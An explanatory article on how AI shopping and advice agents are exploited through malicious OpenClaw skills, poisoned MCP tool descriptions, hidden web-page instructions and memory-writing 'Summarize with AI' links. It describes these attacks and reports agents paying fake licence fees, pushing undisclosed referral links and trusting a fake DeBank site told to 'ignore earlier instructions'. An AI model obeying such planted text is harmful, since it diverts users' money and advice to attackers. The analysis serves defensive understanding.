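# Affiliate injection and front-running through compromised AI assistants

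## What are affiliate commissions, front-running and prompt injection?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a person's behalf through tools such as a web browser, a payment method or a trading account. People use agents to compare bank accounts, shop for a lamp or buy cryptocurrency. Anyone who can get instructions to an agent can make money from these tasks. The agent may give the user a link that earns the attacker a commission, or buy an asset that the attacker bought shortly before at a lower price. In June 2026, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, named these schemes "runtime agentic affiliate injection" and "agentic front-running". It had found one add-on of each kind for an agent called OpenClaw.

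Affiliate marketing and front-running are much older than AI agents. The new element is prompt injection, a weakness in how language models handle text.

### One purchase, from link to payout

Affiliate marketing is advertising that a merchant pays for only when a sale follows. *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing* (Edelman and Brandi, 2014) describes a merchant that sells goods online and an affiliate that runs a website linking to the merchant. A network usually records the clicks and purchases and passes on the payments, but some large merchants, including Amazon, do this themselves. Under the standard rules, an affiliate earns a commission only if a user visits the affiliate's site, clicks its specially coded link and then buys something from the merchant.

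Suppose a blogger reviews a handmade lamp that costs 100 dollars, and the merchant pays a commission of 5%. Amazon's *Associates Program Standard Commission Income Statement* lists the same rate for handmade goods, 4.5% for books and kitchenware, and 10% for luxury beauty products. The blogger joins the merchant's programme and receives an identifier, say "lampblog7". Every link from the blog to the merchant then carries that identifier in its address, which makes it an affiliate link.

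When a reader clicks the link, the browser requests the lamp's page from the merchant's server and sends the identifier with the request. The server returns the page with a cookie, a small text file that the browser stores and sends back on later visits to the same site. The cookie contains "lampblog7". No one has been paid yet, and the reader may close the browser and come back later. How long the blogger can still claim a commission depends on the programme. The complaint in *In re PayPal Honey Browser Extension Litigation* (2026), a suit that affiliates brought against the owner of a coupon-finding browser extension, gives the life of such cookies as 24 hours to 90 days. Amazon's *Associates Program Policies* allow a session of at most 24 hours from the click.

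At checkout, the merchant's server reads the identifier from the cookie and credits the sale to the blogger. On a 100-dollar sale, the merchant pays the blogger 5 dollars and keeps 95, before any fee to the network. The reader would have paid the same without the link, so shoppers have little reason to inspect the end of a web address, where the identifier usually sits.

Shoppers often use several affiliates' links before they buy, so the merchant has to decide whom to pay. Most merchants use last-click attribution, which gives the whole commission to the affiliate whose link the shopper used last before the purchase. In the usual set-up this happens almost automatically, because each new identifier overwrites the previous one. If the reader of the lamp review looks for a discount and returns to the shop through a coupon site's link, the coupon site gets the 5 dollars and the blogger who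 persuaded the reader to buy gets nothing.

Edelman's *Forced Clicks and Stand-Down Violations by Shopping Plugin Phia* describes a shopper who follows a link from Wirecutter, the product-review site of the New York Times, and puts a Polaroid camera in the cart. A shopping plugin then pops open and presents its own affiliate link. The newspaper has paid journalists to test cameras, and the plugin's costs are minimal, yet a click on the plugin's link would move the commission to the plugin. Affiliate networks' contracts require plugins to hold back in this situation, which suggests that the commission rule alone would reward them for stepping in.

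The merchant also cannot easily tell what happened before the shopper arrived. Awin, one of the large networks, defines a click as "the intentional and voluntary following of a link", but a server can only record that a browser opened an address. Snyder and Kanich, in *No Please, After You*, note that the retailer generally cannot determine whether the user meant to visit. Fraudsters were exploiting this long before AI agents existed, by setting an affiliate's cookie without any click (cookie stuffing). According to Edelman and Brandi, merchants also typically accept affiliates they have never met, who have few assets and no reputation, because they reason that a commission paid only after a sale carries little risk.

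An agent that shops or gives advice fits this system well because it often supplies the last link before the merchant's page. Under last-click attribution, that link earns the commission.

### Trading ahead of an order

Front-running means trading ahead of an order one knows is coming, to profit from the price change it causes. Suppose a client tells a broker to buy 200,000 shares of a company whose shares trade at 50 dollars. The broker first buys 5,000 shares at 50 dollars for a private account, then carries out the client's order, which is large enough to raise the price to 51 dollars. The broker then sells the private shares at a profit of almost a dollar each. The client pays more than necessary because the broker had already bought some of the cheapest shares on offer.

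FINRA, the industry regulator for brokerage firms in the United States, prohibits front-running in *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*. A firm may not trade on material, non-public knowledge of an imminent block transaction, which for shares generally means 10,000 or more. The ban extends to options and other instruments whose value follows the share's, and to trades for customers whom the firm has tipped off. FINRA warns that a broker who trades ahead of smaller orders, and so puts the firm's interests before the client's, may break other rules or federal securities law.

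The profit depends on whose order arrives first. Sellers ask different prices, and buyers take the cheapest offers first. If 100 shares are on sale at $10.00, 100 at $10.10 and 100 at $10.20, three people who each buy 100 shares will pay different prices, and the first will pay the least. A small purchase barely moves the price in a busy market but can move it a great deal in a thin one, where few people are selling.

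Some cryptocurrency tokens have the same effect built in. Their price follows a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price based on how many tokens have been sold. If, for example, each token costs one cent more than the one before, the first costs one cent and the thousandth costs ten dollars. Early buyers profit only if others buy after them at higher prices, so knowing in advance that many people are about to buy removes much of the risk.

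A broker has to learn of such a crowd from clients, but someone who controls many agents' instructions can create one and choose when it arrives. Unit 42 describes the operator of one OpenClaw add-on as buying a new token at the lowest price on its curve before allocating any to the agents whose money the add-on had pooled.

### How an agent reads and acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that carries out some of what the model writes. The program first sends the model the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a list of available tools and any notes from earlier sessions. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to open a web page. The program executes the call and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes its next step, and the cycle repeats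 until the model produces a final answer.

A user might ask an AI agent to buy a desk lamp for under 100 dollars, delivered by Friday. The agent searches, opens several shops' pages, reads reviews, finds a stored note that the user likes warm light, picks a lamp and fills in the order form. By the time it chooses, the user's own words are a tiny fraction of the text in the model's context, and strangers wrote most of the rest.

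Some of that text comes from add-ons. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes OpenClaw as an agent that runs on the user's own computer, where it can execute system commands, handle files and send requests over the network. Users extend it with skills, which they mostly find on a public marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a small package built around a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts attached. The agent opens the file when a task calls for it and follows its instructions. Memory works in a similar way. The agent stores facts and preferences as text and reads them again in later sessions, usually with no record of how trustworthy each entry is.

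Agents differ in how much they may do alone. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents in commerce, distinguish four levels:

| Level | What the agent may do with money |
|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Recommends; a human takes every action |
| 1, supervised | Executes pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits; a human approves exceptions |
| 2, delegated | Executes a broad range of transactions within set policies; a human reviews from time to time |
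| 3, fully autonomous | Manages a portfolio or operation; a human sets only goals and constraints |

Mao and colleagues concentrate on Levels 2 and 3, where a planted instruction can lead directly to an unauthorised trade. Affiliate injection can work even through a Level 0 agent, which cannot spend money, because the attacker earns a commission if the user clicks the link the agent recommends and buys.

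Conventional software has some protection against hostile text because it can keep commands separate from data. If a customer posts a product review that reads "delete all orders", a properly written shop program will display the words without acting on them. A language model lacks this separation and receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the customer's review as one stream of text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) argues that connecting models to outside content therefore blurs the line between data and instructions, and that letting a model process untrusted text is comparable to running a stranger's code.

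Developers label each part of a model's input by source, such as the user or a web page, and train the model to give the user's words priority. This makes commands in web pages less likely to succeed. But training only creates a tendency, which clever or unusual wording can overcome, and cannot provide the hard barrier that ordinary programs have.

An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a web page. "Enter SPRING at checkout for 10% off" is grammatically a command, and a good shopping agent should act on it. "Order through this link to keep your warranty" has the same form, but it might be true or somebody might have written it to plant an affiliate identifier. The two sentences differ in who wrote them and why, and the agent often has no reliable way to find that out.

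Prompt injection is text that exploits this confusion to make a model follow an attacker's instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something to override or expose the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in content that the agent will later read, such as a review, an email or a web page, and the victim is a user who has made an ordinary request. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. When the assistant read a web page from the browser's sidebar, instructions on that page could steer it even if they were invisible to the visitor. They also list undisclosed advertising among the possible uses and point out that an injection copied into an agent's memory could outlast the session in which it arrived.

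A malicious skill counts as indirect injection in the broad sense, because the attacker's instruction sits in something the agent reads and the user may never have opened. But the user installed the skill and the agent is supposed to follow it, so an agent that obeys has not mistaken data for an instruction. The user has wrongly trusted whoever wrote the file. This matters in practice because even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still follow a malicious skill.

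### No stolen password

Online theft usually involves taking something secret, such as a password, a card number or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Two of the five malicious skills that Unit 42 identified on ClawHub between February and May 2026 installed programs that steal such data. An attacker who wants to earn a commission or profit from a rising price can do so without stealing secrets, by influencing a choice that the user has already authorised the agent to make, such as which lamp to buy, which link to follow, or which token to buy and when.

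The agent then acts with its own legitimate access. Unit 42 stresses that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, so the skill's instructions take effect through accounts the agent is already logged in to. The merchant receives a real order from a real customer, and the bank sees a payment from the account holder's usual device. The user receives a lamp that meets the request, under 100 dollars and delivered by Friday. The user would learn that a better lamp was available, or that a stranger earned 5 dollars on this one, only by examining the link or repeating by hand the search that the agent was supposed to handle.

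## What did the first two reported cases do?

Unit 42's account, published on 23 June 2026, covers five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three delivered malware, a wider problem that Pogorelec reported on in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). The other two, money-radar and letssendit, consisted of written instructions and came with no malware, so the case against them depends on what those instructions made agents do and who profited. Readers can check parts of the account against archived copies of both skills' ClawHub pages.

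### money-radar and its list of products

The money-radar skill offered advice on overseas financial products to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. According to Unit 42, it compared brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and services for sending money abroad.

Suppose someone in Shanghai asks an agent with this skill which foreign broker to use. The agent opens SKILL.md, which requires it to run a command before answering any financial question. The command downloads referrals.json from laosji.net and parses it with a few lines of Python. The file held about 60 products in eight categories, each with a tracked web address in a field named "referralLink". The agent picks the products that suit the question and copies their addresses into its answer. SKILL.md states in Chinese that these addresses include referrer tracking and that the agent should always use them. If the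 person follows the link and opens an account, the broker credits whoever owns the identifier in it. Unit 42 concludes that the skill existed for its developer's profit, though it does not list the identifiers or trace a payment.

The agent downloads the list afresh on every use, so the publisher could change the advice given by every installed copy by editing one file on laosji.net, without changing the skill itself. Unit 42 points out that the publisher could swap products, change affiliate partners or favour whatever paid the highest commission, all without any action by the user. The word "runtime" in "runtime agentic affiliate injection" means that the links arrive while the agent is working. A remote list also has an innocent use, since financial offers expire and a comparison service has to keep up with them. Unit 42 does not publish versions of the list from different dates, so it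 is unclear whether the publisher ever did more than routine updating.

The "agentic" part of the name refers to where the recommendation comes from. Unit 42 explains that affiliate injection usually intercepts a link that a person was already clicking, whereas money-radar also generated the recommendation. That gives the publisher more influence over the user. A program that swaps the identifier in a shopper's link takes somebody else's commission, but the shopper still reaches the shop they chose. An agent that answers only from a list of products with referral links will never mention a bank without a referral programme, however low its fees. The practical effect depends on what was on the list and whether agents also looked elsewhere. Unit 42 does not compare the listed products with their competitors, so it has shown that the publisher had a reason to make the advice bad, but not that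 the advice was bad.

Unit 42 also alleges that the website, laosji.net, is a known malicious domain that had appeared in paste-jacking campaigns, in which a web page gets visitors to paste an attacker's command into their own computers. If that is right, an agent that fetched a file from the site on every use was exposed to much worse than referral links. But Unit 42 does not describe the campaigns, and the marketplace's reviewer treated the site as an ordinary source of data.

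### Who knew about the referral links?

ClawScan, the ClawHub marketplace's automated reviewer, gave money-radar the verdict "Pass" several weeks before Unit 42 published. ClawHub's *MoneyRadar* (2026), the audit page for the skill, is dated 1 May and quotes the same Chinese rule that Unit 42 later reproduced as evidence against the skill. The audit describes money-radar as a "clear referral-deal lookup skill" with disclosed tracking that fits that purpose, whereas Unit 42 called it an affiliate funnel that presented itself as an adviser.

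Most of ClawHub's audit concerns whether the skill could damage a computer or take over an account. It notes that money-radar asked for no passwords, changed no accounts and ran a download command that could not include a user's text, so the skill looked safe on these points. The audit also warns that the tracked links may create "a promotional incentive users should notice". It advises readers to compare alternatives independently and to go straight to a provider's official site if they do not want tracking.

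That is a real disclosure, but it reaches only some of the people involved. Whoever installs the skill can read the audit page, or open SKILL.md and find the tracking rule, which the skill's Chinese-speaking audience would understand. The agent reads the rule every time it uses the skill, but the person who asks for advice sees only the agent's answer. In the line that ClawHub and Unit 42 both quote, the publisher tells the agent to use the tracked links but doesn't tell it to mention them.

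The person who asks a personal agent for something is often the person who installed the skill, perhaps weeks earlier. But a relative or colleague may use the same agent, and sometimes no person chooses the skill at all. In *Hijacking trust*, researchers at the identity-security company Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent picked one they had planted, explaining that it had the highest score, which they had raised by faking downloads. A warning on a marketplace page does little for a user whose agent chooses the skills.

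The model had just read that the links contained tracking, so it might also have told users about this without being instructed to. Neither Unit 42 nor ClawHub published an answer from an agent running money-radar, and ClawHub states that ClawScan does not execute the skills it reviews. The main gap in the evidence is therefore what users were told. Anyone with a copy of the skill and the list could have filled this gap by asking an agent a few questions.

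Another ClawHub skill, *Referral Codes & Referrals Finder*, is described as an add-on for users who ask for referral links or invitation codes, and returns up to three active ones. These users get what they asked for, so the links don't mislead them. ClawScan judged money-radar as if it were this type of skill, which was reasonable if people used it to find sign-up deals. By Unit 42's description, however, they were asking which bank or broker to choose. Someone who asks that will assume the adviser looked for the best product, so they need to be told about the commission with the answer, and a note to the installer is not an adequate substitute.

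ClawScan's verdict also covered only SKILL.md and the information submitted with it, while the recommendations came from a list on the publisher's server. The publisher could have replaced all 60 products on 2 May without changing the reviewed file. ClawHub tells readers that the agent relies on an external source and that offers can change, but it leaves the checking to them.

"Injection" is a loose term here, because users of money-radar had installed the instructions themselves and the agent was meant to follow them. The narrower term, "affiliate injection", fits if the people who received the links did not know that somebody earned a commission on them. If agents routinely disclosed the commission, money-radar was closer to an ordinary comparison site funded by commissions. The remote list did make prompt injection in the stricter sense possible, because the publisher could have added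 instructions to the product entries and the agent would have read them along with the links. Unit 42 does not report that this happened.

### letssendit and the token launch

The second skill involved meme tokens, cryptocurrency tokens whose price depends mostly on the attention they attract. Participants paid in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and the tokens launched on pump.fun, a platform that sells new tokens along a bonding curve.

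According to Unit 42, agents with the skill pooled their SOL in the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought a token called SENDIT at the lowest price on its curve, before allocating any to the agents. The token then opened to the public, and outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for genuine demand and push the price up. The operator could sell the cheap tokens to them and start again with another wallet. Unit 42 calls this fraud and a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters inflate a price and then sell.

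Much of Unit 42's account describes what the design allowed. Unit 42 states as fact that agents pooled SOL and that the token launched, but it is more tentative on the points that matter most. It writes that the operator "would" buy first, that outsiders "could" mistake the activity for real demand, and that this "could" end in a rug pull, where the promoters sell out and leave other holders with a nearly worthless token.

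The publisher describes letssendit very differently, as a way for people and agents to launch tokens together without having to trust each other. This description comes from SKILL.md, which is included in full on the skill's ClawHub marketplace page, *let's send it*. LLMBase's *let's send it OpenClaw Skill*, a listing in another directory, dates the only version to 2 February 2026.

Under these rules, a creator proposes a token and opens a fundraise with exactly 40 seats. Eight seats cost 1.5 SOL each, eight cost 2 SOL, twelve cost 2.5 SOL and twelve cost 3 SOL, for a total of 94 SOL. Each user may take one seat and may later pay the difference to move to a more expensive one, but may not withdraw while the fundraise is open. An escrow holds the SOL until the fundraise ends. If all 40 seats fill before the deadline, the token launches; otherwise, everyone automatically gets a full refund.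 After a launch, a service called Streamflow handles vesting, releasing tokens to holders over time so that they cannot sell them all at once.

To join, the user had to log in to letssendit.fun with an X account, obtain a key for the service and give the agent a funded Solana wallet. To take a seat, the agent sent SOL to an address and then reported the transaction to the service. ClawHub's copy of SKILL.md suggests that agents monitor open fundraises and commit "when criteria are met", but it sets no criteria, so the user or the model had to supply them.

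Unit 42 calls the participating agents a botnet, which normally means a network of computers controlled by someone their owners know nothing about. People who had created a key and funded a wallet for this purpose knew much more than the owners in an ordinary botnet, but they might have learned of a particular purchase only after the agent had made it.

The two accounts differ on four points:

| Question | Unit 42's account | The skill's SKILL.md |
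|---|---|---|
| Where does the SOL go? | To the operator's wallet | To an escrow, with refunds if seats stay empty |
| Who gets the cheapest tokens? | The operator | Not stated, beyond a promise of "fair distribution" |
| When can early holders sell? | As soon as outsiders push up the price | Gradually, as their tokens vest |
| Which token do agents buy? | SENDIT | Any token that a creator proposes |

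The first of these should be easy to settle. On Solana, the address that received the agents' money could belong to a program that releases funds only under fixed rules, or to an ordinary wallet whose owner can spend them freely. Anyone who has the address can look it up on the public blockchain, but Unit 42 does not publish it, and SKILL.md does not contain one. Using the word "escrow" in a text file does not protect users, so ClawHub's scanner rightly recommended that they check the address and the escrow contracts themselves before committing any SOL.

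The second point is harder, because somebody has to buy first in any group launch. Who is harmed depends on whose money funds that purchase and who keeps the tokens. On a curve where the first token costs one cent and each later token costs one cent more, the first 100 tokens cost $50.50 in total and the next 100 cost $150.50. If the operator privately buys the first 100 and then spends the agents' money on the next 100, the agents pay about three times as much as the operator for the same number of tokens. If the operator instead spends the agents' money on the first 100 and gives them those tokens, the agents get the low price and outsiders pay the higher one. Unit 42's statement that the operator bought before allocating any tokens to the agents is true in both cases, but the agents' owners are the victims only in the first.

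SKILL.md does not resolve this, because it omits the number of tokens each seat earns, the size of the fees, and the shares that the creator and the platform keep. The publisher put the fee structure in a separate file, FEES.md. Implexa's *Let's Send It* is a copy of the raw instructions, and its links to that file and to the technical reference lead to letssendit.fun. An agent that followed them would read whatever was most recently posted there, so the operator of letssendit, like the publisher of money-radar, could change part of what agents read after installation.

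Two details in the instructions bear on who had an advantage. A fundraise passes through a stage called "awaiting creator commit" before it opens to others, so the creator commits first. Creators can also grant a continuing share of the fees to agents that help with a launch, which gives those agents' owners a reason to bring in more buyers. Neither detail proves fraud, and a creator who takes a seat early at a fixed price has not necessarily bought tokens ahead of anyone.

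Vesting would rule out the quick sale Unit 42 describes if it covered the operator's tokens. The publisher claims that vesting is enforced and prevents dumps. But the schedule wouldn't cover tokens the operator bought on pump.fun from a separate wallet, so the operator could sell those at any time. Unit 42 alleges that the operator rotated wallets. Again, the blockchain would show whether this happened, but Unit 42 cites no transactions.

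### What the market data show

A SENDIT token did exist. FXEmpire's market data page, *let's send it (SENDIT) Profile & Statistics*, links it to the fundraising platform. The page, which gives a price from 3 May, values all SENDIT in circulation at $3,128 and lists $35 of trading over the previous day. Solflare, which makes a Solana wallet, lists a value of about $3,900 and daily trading of less than $19 for another date.

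These sums are tiny. If one SOL costs more than about $42, a single full fundraise of 94 SOL is worth more than the entire supply of SENDIT at either page's valuation. The price had fallen by 28% in the 30 days before FXEmpire's figure, which is steep for a share but much less than the collapse that follows a rug pull. With trading at $35 a day, there was also no rally in early May for an operator to sell into.

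That does not clear the operator, because by May a token that promoters had pumped and abandoned in February or March would look much the same as one that hardly anyone ever wanted. Neither page records who bought first, or whether SENDIT itself came out of a 40-seat fundraise.

Unit 42 refers to "multiple confirmed launches" but names no token other than SENDIT and gives no dates or wallet addresses. The publisher's instructions mark token launches as a working feature but don't name a completed one. One documented launch would help a great deal, because the blockchain would show the order of the purchases and where the tokens went next.

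Without evidence that the operator bought privately, it is also uncertain whether "front-running" is the right term. The operator would have known in advance when the agents' pooled money would be used to buy. A private purchase just before that would be front-running in the usual sense, even though the agents' owners had installed the skill themselves, since a broker's clients choose their broker too. If the operator only bought early with the pool's money and waited for the public to buy, there was no known order to run ahead of, because the outsiders had not yet decided to buy.

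### How many people used the skills?

The later copies of ClawHub's page for letssendit show about 1,500 downloads but only one current install and one all-time install. The marketplace collects download and install numbers in different ways, which is why they seem to conflict.

The 1,500 downloads of letssendit do not amount to 1,500 users, since a download only means that someone or something fetched the files. Silverfort found that ClawHub counted the same user or internet address at most once an hour for each skill, so a program that fetched a skill every day would add a download every day. Until a fix in March 2026, a flaw also let anyone raise the count without limit. The Stack reported that an earlier researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, had inflated a skill's downloads and so attracted real ones. There is no sign that anyone inflated letssendit's count.

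The install counter, by contrast, undercounts. The earlier rules in OpenClaw's *Telemetry* counted users only after they logged in and ran a command that synchronised skills with the marketplace. OpenClaw's current rules count logged-in users who install a skill from the command line. Both versions let users switch reporting off, so the one recorded install is a minimum. Agents could also have read the instructions on letssendit.fun without using the marketplace.

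The rules allowed each user one seat, so agents alone could fill a fundraise only with 40 accounts, each with its own login. One person might have run several accounts, and people could presumably join without an agent, since the publisher offered the service to "communities, agents, or both". Either possibility weakens the case for a large network of agents. If most of the seats went to people, or to one person with many accounts, the launch was an ordinary group purchase of a meme token that included a few agents.

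Unit 42 gives no user numbers for money-radar. It documents no loss from either skill, and reports no named victim, sum of money, commission payment or sale by the operator. Harm from money-radar could go unreported, because a person who opened a slightly worse account through a tracked link would have no missing money to report.

### How far to trust Unit 42's account

Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against this kind of threat. In its report, Unit 42 says the company's customers are better protected and lists the relevant products, including one that finds and assesses AI add-ons on a company's computers. A new category of attack, with a new name, is good for that business. This is a reason to check the report's claims one by one, and some are better supported than others.

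The account of money-radar's mechanism is solid. ClawHub's reviewer quoted the tracking rule and the download address while judging the skill harmless, so it had no reason to make the skill look bad. The dispute is over what users understood, and Unit 42's argument there is plausible but lacks direct evidence. The case against letssendit is weaker. The archived instructions show that agents could put SOL into a shared pool for token launches, but only Unit 42 asserts that the operator used the pool to cheat anyone, and it does not publish the transactions that could prove it.

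Unit 42's statement that each of its cases "passed existing detection tools at the time of our analysis" also needs qualification for letssendit. VirusTotal did return a benign verdict, but ClawHub's page shows that the marketplace's own scanner rated the skill "Suspicious" with medium confidence. Although nobody had blocked the skill, the last archived copy on ClawHub before the takedown opens with a warning that recommends a review.

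ClawHub's scanner flagged the marketplace entry for omitting a key that the skill required, and the publisher for not explaining how an agent should protect its wallet keys. Neither objection concerned front-running. Otherwise, the scanner found that the skill appeared to match its description. It recommended using a separate wallet holding little money, running small manual tests before any autonomous use, and requesting the service's source code or an audit report. Following this advice would have limited the damage from a dishonest operator, but the user still would not have known whether the operator was dishonest.

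Unit 42 includes no response from either publisher and does not say whether it asked for one, although the instructions for letssendit gave a contact address.

Unit 42 reported all five skills to ClawHub, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Unit 42 relays no findings from OpenClaw itself about the alleged fraud. The *letssendit* page on ClawKit, a third-party directory, still displayed an install command for the skill after the deletion, though the command may no longer have worked. Both operators also ran their own websites, which a ban from ClawHub does not affect. Unit 42 put laosji.net on its list of malicious addresses but left out letssendit.fun, the site the other skill depended on. It does not mention any removal of copies that users had already installed, and a copy of money-radar would keep fetching its list as long as the publisher kept the site online.

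## How does an attacker's instruction reach an agent that shops or gives advice?

People who used money-radar installed its instructions themselves. An attacker who cannot get anyone to install a skill can put instructions in other text the agent reads, including its tool descriptions, the web pages it opens and the notes in its memory. Some of these instructions affect a single purchase, but others can keep influencing the agent's advice long after the user has forgotten where they came from.

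### Tool descriptions and tool output

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting language models to outside services. A supplier runs an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools, such as a web search or a weather forecast. When a user connects the server, the agent's software requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns a name and description for each, and the software adds them to the text that the model reads. The model relies mainly on these names and descriptions to decide which tool suits a request.

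The supplier writes these tool descriptions and can put instructions in them. The model reads the instructions even if it never uses the tool, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out, so a currency converter could influence which shop an agent recommends. The text comes back in every session until the user disconnects the server. A cautious user may be able to read the descriptions first but can still miss some instructions. Embrace The Red's *MCP* describes instructions written in special characters that the model can read but that do not appear on the screen.

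A tool's supplier can also put instructions in the tool's output, which the model reads after each use. A June 2026 report said that Consensus, a search tool for research papers, had steered Anthropic's model Claude in this general way, making it advertise a Consensus subscription. This is milder than inserting a stranger's referral link, because Consensus was promoting its own product to people who had chosen to connect its tool. But a user who sees the suggestion in Claude's answer may still take it for Claude's own advice.

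A tool's description can influence an agent's choice without giving any instruction. In *MPMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether praise alone could get a tool chosen more often. They connected an agent to six servers that did the same job, one of them the attacker's, so a model choosing at random would pick the attacker's 16.7% of the time. They tested five models on eight kinds of service, including web search and cryptocurrency prices, with ten requests for each service. In the simplest version of the attack, the description opened with one sentence of extravagant praise for the tool. The models then chose that tool every time in almost all combinations of model and service.

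A human reviewer would probably notice such a boast, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the description more subtly, in advertising styles such as an appeal to emotion or expert authority. GPT-4o then altered and combined the drafts over several rounds, keeping those that looked least suspicious. With the resulting descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the attacker's tool for 92% of requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 63% and GPT-4o for 22%, averaged over all styles and services. When five language models judged the descriptions, they flagged 37.5% of the boastful ones, 10% of the honest originals and at most 5% of the rewritten ones.

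Results varied widely around these averages. With exaggerated wording, Claude chose the attacker's tool for 90% of the requests to fetch a web page, but never for web search, cryptocurrency prices or the time. Zero is below chance, so the wording seems to have made the model less likely to choose the tool in those cases. In another test with eight time servers, six of which used manipulative names or descriptions, three of the five models always chose a plainly described one. The advantage may therefore shrink once many suppliers use such wording.

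Wang and colleagues estimate that the method could shift more than $200,000 a year between suppliers of web search tools alone. Their experiment supports the estimate's first step, that wording can determine which tool a model chooses when all of them do the same job. It doesn't show whether praise would lead a model to choose a worse or more expensive tool, which is what would hurt the user. The five models tested also all date from 2025 or earlier.

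### Web pages, listings and reviews

A tool's description can do harm only after a user connects the tool, but text on a web page can reach an agent without that step. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a single product page may combine a seller's listing, customers' reviews, advertisements and the shop's recommendations. An attacker can therefore publish text where agents will read it without breaking into the shop's website or the user's computer. An agent comparing kettles cannot skip the reviews, because the user wants to know what customers wrote.

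Text on a page usually influences an agent only during the visit, unless the agent saves something to memory. But the text stays online for later visitors until someone removes it. The user rarely sees it. Its author can make the letters invisibly small, match their color to the background or place them far outside the visible part of the page. Software that extracts the page's text for a model may still pick them up.

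Some attackers build whole websites to deliver instructions to agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler by early July 2026, describes a site that posed as documentation for an invented Python library. The operator filled the page with search terms so that an agent searching for help with a programming error would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 developer licence as the way to fix the error. The operator repeated the claim in the page's structured metadata, a machine-readable summary meant for search engines, along with a link to a card payment page. Visitors could also pay about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, after which the site displayed a fake licence key.

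Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. According to SC Media, the other sites asked for small payments on pretexts such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses. A model can easily treat a payment of a few dollars in the middle of a task as a routine cost, and so can anyone who later checks the bill.

It is unclear whether any agent paid. The wallet address in the page's code had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that the operator may have used it in earlier attacks. Human developers could also see the payment options, so a payment through the page would not prove that an agent had made it.

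Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, and tested it with 26 language models in a closed environment without real money. Four of the 26 models paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler had set no spending limit and had told the agent to decide which tools to use, both of which favour the attacker. The share of models that paid is not the chance that any one agent will pay. The test measured vulnerability in a laboratory to text that a real attacker wrote, although Zscaler describes the results as "measurable real-world impact".

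The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at debank.auction. Hidden text told models to ignore their earlier instructions, rank this address first for searches about DeBank and avoid the word "auction". The page contained nothing about payment. The operator presumably hoped assistants would send people to the fake site, where they might enter login details or connect a wallet.

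Whether a model accepted the false site depended on what else it had read. When Zscaler also supplied the official DeBank site, none of the 26 models accepted the false one. GPT-5.4 marked the false site as legitimate when given other web pages but not the official site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the false page. An agent that reads several independent pages before recommending a financial site is more likely to notice the fraud, but it also reads more untrusted text.

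Zscaler was not the first to find such pages. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, lists a dozen examples from live websites. Six of them concern money or recommendations:

| What the text was meant to make an agent do | Where the author put it |
|---|---|
| Buy a pair of running shoes for $45 | Outside the visible part of the page |
| Subscribe the user to a paid plan | In a script that runs when the page loads |
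| Make a donation through a payment link | In the page's metadata |
| Send $5,000 to a PayPal account | In a part of the page that browsers do not display |
| Write only favourable reviews of a spa | In tiny letters in the background colour |
| Treat an imitation of a betting site as the official one | In plain view at the foot of the page |

Attackers most often put their instructions in plain visible text, which made up 37.8% of the methods in Unit 42's data. Their most common aims were making a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past automated content moderation (9.5%). Forced payments were not among the top three aims, so they accounted for no more than 9.5% of the total.

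The two companies' findings also overlap. The running-shoe site, runners-daily-blog.com, appears in Zscaler's list of sites from the licence-key campaign, so the two reports of forced purchases are at least partly about the same operator.

Google looked for such text more widely in April 2026, using Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. It searched for typical phrases, had its Gemini model sort the matches and then checked the results by hand. Before this filtering, most matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection. The rest included pages whose owners wanted AI assistants to promote their business over others. One text was so elaborate that Google thought an automated marketing tool had produced it.

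Google's main statistic, a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, is weak evidence about this commercial use because the malicious category covers attempts to steal or destroy data, and Google counts self-promotion separately. Google gives no absolute numbers, and it found that most of the people writing the injections seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any page behind a login, so it may miss places where shoppers' agents would encounter such text.

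People have put instructions on live web pages to influence how agents spend money and what they advise. Unit 42, Zscaler and Google do not document any user losing money because of such an instruction.

### Links that write to memory

Ordinary businesses have found a way to make their influence last beyond one visit. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that links to the website of an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot, with a prompt written into the address. When the user clicks the button, the assistant opens in the browser and loads the prompt as if the user had typed it.

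The website's owner chooses the prompt's wording. In the cases Microsoft reported in February 2026, the prompt contained a request to summarize the page and a second instruction, typically to remember the company as a trusted source for future conversations. An assistant that complies saves this alongside the user's genuine preferences. If the user asks for advice on the same subject weeks later, the assistant reads the saved note before it answers. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

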